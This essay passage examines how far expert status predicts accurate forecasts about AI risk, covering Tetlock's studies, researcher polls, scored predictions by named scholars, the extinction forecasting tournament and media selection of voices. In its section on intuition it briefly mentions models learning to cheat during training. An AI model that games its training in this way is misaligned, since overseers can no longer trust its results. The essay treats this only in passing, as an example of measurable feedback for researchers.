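A scholar who has read the main arguments about AI risk may still judge them badly. As Goldman suggested, one way to assess a scholar's judgement is to look at predictions that have already come true or failed. These records show whether eminent experts generally predict better than obscure ones, and occasionally how well a particular scholar has predicted.

### Whether status predicts accuracy

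The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of expert prediction. According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years, and by 2003 he had analysed more than 82,000 of their predictions. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

Jason Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* how Tetlock scored experts' predictions. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government gaining strength, losing it or staying the same at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them. Tetlock measured calibration, or how closely the stated probabilities matched how often the predicted events happened. He also measured discrimination, which rewards high probabilities for events that happen and low ones for events that don't. A good forecaster needs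 both, since someone who always gives each of three outcomes a one-third chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which outcome is more likely.

The experts barely beat that strategy, although they typically had doctorates and averaged 12 years of experience. They did no better in their own fields than outside them, and they were less accurate than a simple rule of predicting that the recent past would continue. In Knowledge at Wharton's interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that events the experts were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time. But the experts did much better than a comparison group of Berkeley undergraduates, a result that people who cite the study against experts tend to leave out.

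CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) reports that the only consistent difference among the experts was that the more famous ones did worse. Jason Collins names a different factor, style of thinking. Tetlock divided experts into hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big idea, and foxes, who combine many small ideas and change their minds more readily. The foxes were more accurate. In *The problem with punditry*, Tetlock argues that hedgehogs' confidence wins them attention and also leads them into mistakes, which would explain both findings. If he is right, listeners should give less weight to AI scholars who express sweeping certainty, but should not discount a cautious scholar for being famous.

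Deep knowledge doesn't guarantee accurate predictions either. Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* quotes the critic Louis Menand's summary of the book, which says that experts predict less accurately the more self-confident and famous they are and, beyond a certain point, the more they know. That counts against alignment specialists and frontier practitioners at least as much as against textbook writers.

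Tetlock's figures for extreme forecasts give both optimists and pessimists about AI reason for caution. Between 1985 and 2005, experts he calls boomsters gave rosy ten-year scenarios a 65% probability, but only 15% came true. Doomsters gave bleak ones 70%, and 12% came true. Someone who is 70% sure of an AI catastrophe within ten years should be troubled by this record. It is much less relevant to someone who puts the chance at 10%, because Tetlock was describing people who thought disaster likely.

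Foxes were especially prone to overestimating the probability of detailed scenarios. When Tetlock divided the question of Canada's possible breakup into many such scenarios, experts' probabilities added up to an average of 158%, and the foxes' to 209%, because each scenario seemed plausible once they had pictured it. Someone who has just read five vivid accounts of an AI takeover could easily overestimate its probability in the same way.

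The study may also understate how well experts predict. The economist Bryan Caplan objects that Tetlock asked difficult questions with a narrow range of sensible answers, which favored the strategy of giving every answer the same probability. Experts would have looked better if some questions had been easy.

Political forecasting is an unusually hard test, so it helps to see how experts do on factual questions in their own science. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) reports on six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, epidemiology and ecology. After brief introductions, participants privately rated how well they expected themselves and one another to do, on a scale from 0 to 10. They then answered five to ten questions whose answers the organisers knew, discussed them and answered again.

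The ratings matched people's years of experience fairly well, and participants rated themselves much as their peers rated them (a correlation of 0.85). But the ratings did not significantly predict who was accurate in any of the workshops. The average answer after discussion was usually at least as accurate as the most highly regarded participant's answer.

Burgman and colleagues conclude that status can't identify the best performers, which may be slightly too strong. No workshop had more than 25 people, so only a large effect would have been statistically significant. Higher-rated experts were closer to the truth in four workshops before discussion and in five after it. Weighted by workshop size, the average correlation between status and accuracy was about 0.18 in both rounds, so status would explain roughly 3% of the differences in accuracy.

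Later studies had similar results. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 people answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef, and neither age nor academic title made a clear difference. However, people with at least one technical publication were better calibrated than people with none. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* found no link between education, publications or experience and success at predicting which research findings would replicate. Its more accurate participants were more likely to say that a claim was outside their expertise.

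These studies are a reason to think that, among people who know the subject, having written a famous textbook is weak evidence of being a better forecaster. They all compared people with some relevant background, so they don't justify preferring a random stranger to a professor.

### When intuition deserves trust

Some experts clearly have reliable intuitions. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out which ones do. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions within seconds. They were surprised by how much they agreed.

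In "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise", Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argue that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. It develops only when a situation contains reliable cues and a person has enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, and some of the cues they used were not yet in the medical literature. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

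Bad feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often had a feeling that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by touching the patient's tongue and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions kept coming true.

AI catastrophe meets neither condition. Nobody has seen a civilisation build superhuman machines, so nobody knows which cues reliably predict catastrophe, and nobody can practise predicting it. When Wooldridge finds runaway self-improvement "deeply implausible", or Hubinger feels that the chance of extinction exceeds 10%, the feeling itself is very weak evidence. A listener can still assess each man's arguments separately, because Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, not explicit reasoning. But they also found that people feel certain when their information fits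 together well, even if it is flimsy, so a scholar's confidence isn't a sign that his argument is sound.

Researchers do get feedback on some parts of the risk question. Kahneman and Klein think it is normal for professionals to be skilled at some parts of their job and not at others, which they call fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, may be good with accounts receivable but poor at noticing fraud. Engineers who train frontier models soon learn whether a new method made a model better at programming, and alignment specialists can learn whether a change in training made a model cheat less. Mitchell gets similar feedback when she tests models on abstract concepts. Because of this feedback, these researchers' hunches about next year's models deserve some trust, but that trust doesn't extend to their hunches about human extinction.

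Kahneman and Klein go further and say long-term political forecasting is impossible because history is too complex. They ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. If they are right, no group can reliably forecast whether AI will end in disaster by 2100, since that depends on politics as well as technology.

### What polls of senior researchers got right

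*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a 1972 poll in which Donald Michie questioned 67 British and American computer scientists. About 17% expected computers to show adult human intelligence in 20 years, and they were wrong. Asked whether machines might eventually take over human affairs, about half of those who answered called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial. Researchers were already divided when machines could do very little, so recent events can't be the only cause of the division.

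By 2006 opinion had changed. At a conference at Dartmouth College that year, 41% of the audience said machines would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years. The audience included every surviving participant in the 1956 workshop that founded the field. Neither prediction has been settled, but both look less likely to be right than they did then.

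Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran their own polls in 2012 and 2013. One of their four groups consisted of the 100 most cited living authors in AI, mostly senior people doing technical work. Only 29 replied. They estimated when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and their median answers were a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. On average, they thought such machines would have an 8% chance of leading to existential catastrophe and a further 13% chance of being bad on balance. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence gave 24% and 12%.

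No such machine existed in 2024, as someone who gave it a 10% chance should have expected. The later dates can't be scored yet. The poll is more useful on methods, because respondents also ticked the research approaches they thought would contribute most. Across all four groups, about 40% chose neural networks, fewer than chose cognitive science (48%) or integrated cognitive architectures (42%). Only 36% chose large datasets. Müller and Bostrom found no significant differences between groups except on copying the brain, so the most cited scholars were apparently no better than the others at spotting what was coming. Yet in the autumn of 2012, a neural network had just won an important image recognition contest by a wide margin.

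Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In 2016 he asked 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), researchers honoured for a long record of achievement, when superintelligence would arrive. He used Bostrom's definition, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni considered anything more than 25 years away to be beyond the foreseeable horizon, and announced that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity.

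Russell, who was one of the 67.5%, objected. He and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked only about dates, not threats, and that a danger can be serious even if it is more than 25 years away, as with climate change. They added that the results were just what one would expect from Bostrom's data, and that Etzioni could equally have written that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

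They were clearly right on the main point, because a date is not a probability of disaster. But they also wrote that more than half of the most cited researchers who answered Bostrom's poll saw at least a 15% chance of a bad outcome, without mentioning that only 29 of these researchers had answered. "More than half" could therefore be as few as 15 people. In a brief published reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that time would tell.

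All 80 Fellows correctly said that superintelligence would not arrive within ten years, which is the only part of the question that can be checked so far. Whether their other answers were right depends on what happens before and after 2041. But an expert could have been right about the first decade for bad reasons, and the question didn't cover what AI would be able to do in the meantime.

Dafoe and Russell cite Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist of his day, as an example of a failed reassurance. On 11 September 1933 he called the idea of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example is a good warning against trusting eminence, but eminent people must have been right to dismiss ideas far more often than they were wrong, and those cases are forgotten.

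In March 2025 an AAAI panel on the future of AI research published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. Four months later AI systems reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Russell has since told Mint that an OpenAI system solved about 400 of the 4,000 most important problems in mathematics within days.

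Neither event proves the 76% wrong, because mathematics is only one subject. Developers have also done more than scale up. For instance, they have trained models to reason before they answer, and it is debatable whether that counts as a current approach, so the survey is hard to score even in hindsight. Still, anyone who expected existing methods to stop yielding much progress soon after March 2025 was mistaken.

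### Predictions by named scholars

Few scholars make predictions precise enough to score. One exception is the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory and a long-standing critic of AI hype. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions with dates attached, covering self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has scored them publicly every January since.

Brooks's record on AI is mixed. He was about right that a program able to keep track of a long conversation without falling into obvious patterns would not appear in a laboratory before 2023 or in wide use before 2025. He also expected the field to agree on its next big thing after deep learning between 2023 and 2027, but the next big thing was the language model, which is a form of deep learning. And he predicted that no driverless taxi service would take passengers between arbitrary points in a major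 American city before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024, so he was about eight years too cautious, unless Waymo's stops are not arbitrary enough to count.

Brooks's "no earlier than" format favours sceptics, because such a prediction stays right as long as the event doesn't happen, but critics can at least check it against the date.

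LeCun made a riskier prediction in January 2022, when he said on a podcast that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, however large the model became. Chatbots were answering questions like this correctly within about a year. Wooldridge gave no dates in *The Road to Conscious Machines* (2020), but he listed understanding a story and answering questions about it among the tasks that AI was nowhere near solving. Language models now do this routinely. Strictly speaking, he made no false prediction, but he underestimated how close AI was to this ability, and his reassurances about AI risk also depend on judgements of that kind.

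People who worry about AI make mistakes in the other direction. In 2016, years before his public warnings about extinction, Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Hospitals still employ plenty of radiologists, which illustrates that a system can do well on test images without being able to do the job.

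Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance. In early 2022 they each gave a probability that an AI would reach gold medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16% and Christiano said 8%. It happened, so Yudkowsky deserves somewhat more credit, but both had thought it unlikely.

In this small collection, the sceptics tended to underestimate AI and Hinton overestimated it. But these predictions are well known because they were striking, and a partisan could easily pick examples that embarrass either side. They are also all about what AI can do, so they don't test anyone's judgement of whether it will cause a catastrophe.

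In late 2026, Russell forecast that artificial general intelligence was one to four years away, which means between late 2027 and late 2030. The forecast is still unresolved. It seems far from his answer to Etzioni ten years earlier, although both could be right if superintelligence takes more than a decade to follow. Scoring the forecast will also require an agreed definition of artificial general intelligence. Norvig argued in an October 2023 essay, written with Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, that it had already arrived in the most important respects, so he and Russell could disagree in 2030 about whether the same system fulfilled the forecast.

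If nothing of the sort exists by the end of 2030, listeners should trust Russell less on timing. His argument that developers can't safely specify a powerful system's goals would be unaffected, because it doesn't depend on a date. He and Dafoe said the same of the case for concern in Bostrom's book.

### The extinction tournament

In later work, Tetlock found some people who forecast much better than the experts in his first study. He calls them superforecasters and selects them for unusually accurate predictions on questions that have since been settled. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought 80 of them together with 89 experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. Participants had to explain their forecasts and discuss them with one another, and could earn money for persuasive explanations.

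The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that "extinction" meant a population below 5,000. The figures therefore exclude permanent disempowerment, which AI Impacts included in its question.

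*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. Several participants said afterwards that the discussion had been slow and laborious, with long waits for replies, so the format may partly explain the result.

The experts weren't a representative sample of their fields. About 42% of them had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that treats AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Someone who spends months of spare time debating human extinction probably takes the risk more seriously than the average AI researcher does.

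The institute has since checked the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that most people in the tournament underestimated AI, and that the superforecasters underestimated it by more. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
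|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts may have understood AI better, which would be some reason to prefer their 3%. But they did worse than the superforecasters on two questions about green technology, where progress was slower than expected. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also overestimated, by more than the superforecasters did, how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. Different experts answered the different questions, but the pattern suggests that specialists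 generally expect their technology to advance quickly, and AI happened to do so.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but neither beat simply assuming that current trends would continue. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical participant's. Burgman found a similar benefit from averaging answers in his workshops.

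The most important result for AI risk is that participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk, with every correlation close to zero. A listener therefore can't use these accuracy scores to choose between 3% and 0.38%.

The superforecasters' error about AI progress gives them a reason to revise their estimates of the risk. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that they more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI when they assumed that artificial general intelligence, or AI with a similarly transformative effect, would arrive by 2070. Four times 0.38% is about 1.5%, so faster progress would explain much of the gap between them and the experts, but a superforecaster who had been certain of it might still have been less worried than the experts.

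### Bringing the two sides closer

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tried more intensively to find out why people disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find questions whose answers would change their minds.

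They ended about as far apart as they began. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%. Their estimates were much closer when the institute asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including major falls in population and widespread misery. The sceptics' median was then about 30%, and the worried group's was about 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about whether powerful AI could do so much damage this century, because the sceptics thought that technology and society usually change more slowly than that.

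A newer study by the institute makes the assumption about speed explicit. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In a wave from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panellists estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers.

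| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An expert who accepts these figures and thinks slow progress is three times as likely as rapid progress would put the risk by 2100 at 4% (0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10%). If she reversed the odds, it would be 8%. This ignores rates of progress in between, but it shows how a forecast of capability affects a forecast of catastrophe. Others can check only the capability forecast by 2030.

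The superforecasters on the panel also take the risks of AI seriously. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, while the experts gave 62% and the public 35%. Superforecasters seem to doubt extreme outcomes in particular. An air traffic failure like the one Wooldridge fears would fit their expectations.

### From short questions to one event

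Superforecasters got that title for their accuracy on questions that resolved in about two years or less, but the tournament asked them about the next 78 years. Some of their habits should still help, such as thinking in probabilities and changing their minds when the evidence changes. They also usually start from how often something has happened before, which works well for an election or a border war but can't be done for a technology that nobody has built.

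A forecaster's estimate of AI risk depends largely on what they compare AI with. They will estimate a tiny risk if they compare it with earlier predictions of the end of the world, all of which failed, but a large one if they compare it with the arrival of humans, which went badly for many other species. A record of predicting inflation and elections is little help in deciding which comparison is better. One commenter on the tournament thought the two sides disagreed mainly about whether to reason from the details of AI or from how similar predictions had turned out.

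Simple rules can also do well on short-term questions, which is another reason to be cautious about track records. Predicting that nothing would change did as well on the 38 questions as the typical superforecaster, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who applied the same rule to human extinction would be right every year until extinction happened.

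Short-term questions can also fail to separate people who disagree about the long run. The tournament participants most worried about AI and those least worried gave surprisingly similar answers to 45 questions about the nearer future. If two people make the same predictions for 2030, what happens by then can't show which of them is right about 2100. More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom says that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. The results will be a good test of who understands the pace of AI, but a weaker test of who understands its danger.

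Humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about which group predicted better. The experts who put the chance of extinction from AI at 3% gave survival a 97% chance, and the superforecasters who put it at 0.38% gave survival a 99.62% chance. Someone who had trusted both groups equally should then trust the superforecasters only slightly more, at about 50.7% to 49.3%. Telling a 3% risk from a 0.38% risk by counting extinctions would require hundreds of separate worlds that had each built advanced AI.

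Some good forecasters may disagree with the superforecasters. Another commenter on the tournament listed forecasters with especially strong recent records, including the prediction site Metaculus and the group Samotsvety, and noted that their estimates of AI catastrophe were higher than the average superforecaster's. He admitted that he had only a few names, that they belonged to overlapping communities, and that he might have noticed them because his own estimate was high.

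## Correcting for whose opinions get heard

Like that commenter, anyone who follows AI risk through the news may be hearing an unrepresentative set of opinions. A scholar's opinion reaches the public only if the scholar is willing to give it, in an interview or by signing a statement. A reporter or event organiser then usually has to choose that scholar, and readers have to share what the scholar said. Some opinions are more likely than others to get through each stage.

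Suppose a field has 100 scholars. Eighty have moderate views on AI risk, ten are very alarmed and ten dismiss the danger. Reporters like strong opinions, so they quote 5% of the moderates and 30% of the others. That gives them four moderates, three alarmed scholars and three dismissive ones. Six of the ten people they quote hold extreme views, compared with 20 of the 100 scholars.

Sharing can make this worse. If an article quoting a moderate gets 10,000 views, one quoting a dismissive scholar gets 50,000 and one quoting an alarmed scholar gets 200,000, the ten articles get 790,000 views in total. Articles quoting alarmed scholars then account for 76% of the views, while those quoting moderates, who are 80% of the field, account for 5%.

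The news in this example can be distorted even if every scholar is sincere and every reporter quotes them accurately. A reader who knew the reporters' rates could undo the reporters' part of the distortion. If the rates are 5% for moderates and 30% for the others, each moderate in the news represents 20 in the field and each of the others represents about three, which gives the original 80 and 20. Nobody knows the real rates, so a reader can only make a rough correction.

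### Who chooses to speak

Moderates often have the least reason to speak. For *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) asked British AI researchers why they talk to the public. Kate Devlin of King's College London said she wanted to correct myths about AI. A colleague who thought the coverage was about right would not have had that reason to speak. But Wooldridge told the interviewers he had come to see commenting on AI as part of his role.

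People who are alarmed may go to more trouble to be heard. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk more freely about the dangers, according to Prospect. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that people who speak out against AI companies can also get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, though it rightly adds that this doesn't invalidate their warnings. But confidentiality agreements have kept some worried researchers quiet, and others may fear sounding foolish. A researcher who thinks the risk is around 5%, and isn't very sure, has less reason to speak out than one who wants to dismiss the risk or warn about it.

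### What a list of signatures shows

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, tried to make it easier for people to voice concerns about the most severe risks of advanced AI. Its *Statement on AI Risk* acknowledges that voicing them can be difficult. It offered people a single sentence to sign, which called for making it "a global priority" to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

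Several textbook authors signed the statement, and the organisers advertised this. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) credited Russell and Norvig with the standard textbook on AI and listed them directly below the heads of three leading AI companies. It also listed Ian Goodfellow and Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the standard deep learning textbook, and Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the standard one on reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards).

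Norvig's signature is the most informative of these because it shows that in 2023, at least, he thought the risk of extinction from AI deserved the same kind of attention as nuclear war. Someone who had heard only his interviews could easily think he dismissed that risk. But we can't tell from his signature, or from those on the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, how likely the signer thought a disaster was.

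The press release blurred this point with a headline saying that top AI scientists were warning of a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", although the signatories had agreed only that both risks should be priorities. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who signed the statement, later explained on his blog that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and not on the word "extinction". A short statement attracts more signatures than a long one because people can agree with it for different reasons, which also makes each signature harder to interpret.

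A missing signature is even harder to interpret. Neither Wooldridge nor Mitchell is among the names displayed at the top of the Center's page. The press release doesn't mention Aaron Courville, the third author of the deep learning textbook, or Richard Sutton, who wrote the reinforcement learning textbook with Barto. Any of the four might have thought the risk negligible, disliked the wording, distrusted the organisers or never received an invitation. Around the launch, the organisers apparently weren't updating the public list, so even some people who had signed were missing from it.

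Suppose the organisers of a statement invite 200 of a country's 1,000 AI professors to sign it, and 100 do. At most 100 refused, and some of those may have missed the email. The other 800 never had the chance to sign, so a critic who said that 900 professors did not sign would be accurate but misleading. A survey at least records disagreement as well as agreement, though many of those invited don't reply.

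Journalists and organisers nonetheless treat a missing signature as news. The Decoder reported the statement under the subheading "Yann LeCun and Meta missing from the list", and the press release noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. LeCun had already said publicly that he doesn't consider AI an existential threat, so his absence added little. Mitchell argued the same side at the Munk Debate a month later. If a scholar has said nothing on the subject, a missing signature doesn't show what they think.

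### Whom reporters quote

Brennen and colleagues looked up the 150 most cited academic AI specialists in Britain and the same number in the United States. They counted how often 34 British and 80 American news outlets had mentioned each of them up to September 2019. Ten people received 77% of the mentions in Britain, and ten received 70% in the United States. More than half of the scholars in each country had never appeared in those outlets.

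The ten scholars with the most academic citations received 7.5% of the news mentions in Britain and 3.6% in the United States, and the researchers found no statistically significant relationship between citations and mentions. Ties to industry were the strongest predictor of mentions. Scholars with such ties received an estimated 35 times as many mentions in Britain and 21 times as many in the United States, though these estimates are very uncertain. Companies' large publicity departments may explain some of the difference, but companies also like to hire academics who are already well known.

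Habit also affects whom reporters quote. One British technology journalist said that once reporters find someone with "a plausible manner" who speaks well, they may keep going back to that person for too long. Some journalists admitted taking quotes from other outlets' articles. A reader who sees a scholar's warning in five newspapers may therefore be reading one interview five times, like the listener in Goldman's example who hears a rumour from four people.

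A later study, Barakat's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also found a heavy reliance on industry. Of the people quoted in the New York Times' AI coverage from January to March 2024, 67% worked for technology companies. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analysed 208 articles that three leading American newspapers published between July 2021 and June 2022. They found that articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers.

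None of these studies measured whether writing a textbook gets a scholar quoted more often, or counted how many of the people quoted feared extinction. Brennen and colleagues recorded citations, field, length of career, gender and industry ties, while the other two studies classified sources by their employer or their stake in the product. An industry source in 2021 was probably praising a product, but by September 2026 industry sources also included Coxon and Hubinger. Relying on company staff could therefore have made coverage too cheerful in 2021 and too frightening in 2026.

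### The textbook in the headline

Russell gave testimony in December 2025 for the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. PC Gamer covered it in *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, with a headline that quotes him saying that, in the extinction scenario, "the human race is cooked".

The testimony quoted in the article is more careful. A lawyer asked whether there was a scientifically reliable way to estimate the risk of extinction as a percentage. Russell called that the right question and said it was very difficult, partly because nobody understands how these systems work. He didn't know where the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of 25% came from, except that it was a best guess. His own figure, about 1 in 100 million per year, was for the risk that people would accept. He said that nothing he had heard from company heads or other experts suggested the real risk was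 anywhere near that low. A person could agree with all of this and still think humanity will probably survive.

An editor could just as accurately put "literally wrote the textbook" above one of Norvig's more hopeful opinions. The credential shows that the person is well informed, but readers may think the opinion comes from the textbook.

Other outlets have used the credential in different ways. The podcast *The Diary of a CEO* called its December 2025 interview with Russell "The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI", according to the title of Shortform's summary of the episode. A podcast host at the Carnegie Council (2020) more accurately introduced him as the co-author of a "hugely influential textbook". The headline of Bove's article called him a "top researcher" and did not mention the book.

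Scholars who play down the risk of extinction have been introduced differently. When the Los Angeles Times quoted Mitchell, the columnist mentioned her institute and her more than 40 years of following the field, but not her book. RNZ's headline called Wooldridge an Oxford professor. Talking Points Memo introduced Gary Marcus as a highly respected and knowledgeable "critic/skeptic of AI", which complimented him but also gave readers his opinion in advance. Barakat noticed something similar in the New York Times, which usually presented academics from outside the industry as sceptics or contrarians, whatever they had said.

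These few examples can't establish that editors save the textbook credential for alarming opinions. Neither Mitchell nor Wooldridge "wrote the textbook on AI" in the sense that Russell did. A fairer test would compare how journalists introduce Russell and Norvig, who share the credential, but none of the content analyses does this.

An introduction can also lower someone's standing. Prospect described Coxon as a "junior researcher". Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects Coxon's forecast but considers it absurd to call him entry-level, because he had worked on a technical team at OpenAI for over two years. Marcus does better than either label by distinguishing the claims that are within Coxon's expertise from those that aren't, and he complains that journalists rarely do the same.

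### What people share, and who turns up

Within days, Coxon's resignation post had over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Hubinger's reply had 37.2 million in Marcus's copy of it. These figures don't measure agreement, since some people must have seen the posts several times and others shared them to mock them. But they help explain why expert opinion seemed to change so suddenly. Axios described millions of people discovering that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction, but AI Impacts had been asking researchers about such outcomes since 2016.

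Big Technology complained in September that only two opinions were reaching the public: that AI has a good chance of killing everyone, and that such warnings are marketing. If that is right, the sharing of posts and articles had filtered out most of what researchers think, including the many estimates between 1% and 20%.

Audiences are also self-selected, and a Harvard event in March 2026 shows how much this can matter. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a public talk to about 180 people on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares wrote with the event's moderator, Greg Kestin, compares the answers of the 89 attendees who completed surveys both before and after the event.

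Before Soares spoke, the median answer for the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was already in the 40–60% range, compared with 10% in AI Impacts' latest survey of researchers. Some of that gap is due to the question, because the Harvard organisers told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. But they also asked whether people agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, word for word, and 93% did. In earlier polls with the same wording, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed.

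Those polls took place in 2023 and 2024, and opinion may have shifted since. Only 4% of the 89 were undergraduates, so the audience also differed in other ways. Still, the difference between 93% and 40% is hard to explain unless people who were already worried were keener to attend. Knowing more about the subject doesn't seem to explain the high estimates, since attendees who had read a lot about AI risk started with about the same estimates as those who had read little.

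The event then raised people's estimates further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median rose to the 60–80% range and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. These groups are small, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll.

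A reporter could truthfully have written that most people surveyed at a Harvard lecture put the risk at 40% or more. Readers would have learned something about who goes to a lecture on a book with that title, but very little about what people at Harvard generally think.

### Two complaints about the coverage

Critics of the coverage in the autumn of 2026 had two nearly opposite complaints. The first was that attention to extinction was crowding out attention to harms that are happening now or will happen soon. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, told Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that people should obviously worry about an apocalypse, but that he had "1,000 other things" to worry about too. One was jobs, where he thought governments could still encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing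 them. He was promoting a new book billed as a field guide to AI, yet the first question in the published interview was about existential risk.

Marcus goes further and argues that a decade of talk about doom has itself done damage. In his view, each new warning leads investors to give the leading AI companies billions more, and the resulting concentration of power is dangerous. This is possible, but he doesn't show that the warnings attracted the money. Investors may have cared more about how many people were paying for the products.

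In September, the science writer Philip Ball made the related complaint that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI (Ball, 2026, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*). He also wrote the October article in Prospect, so readers of both magazines heard from the same critic twice.

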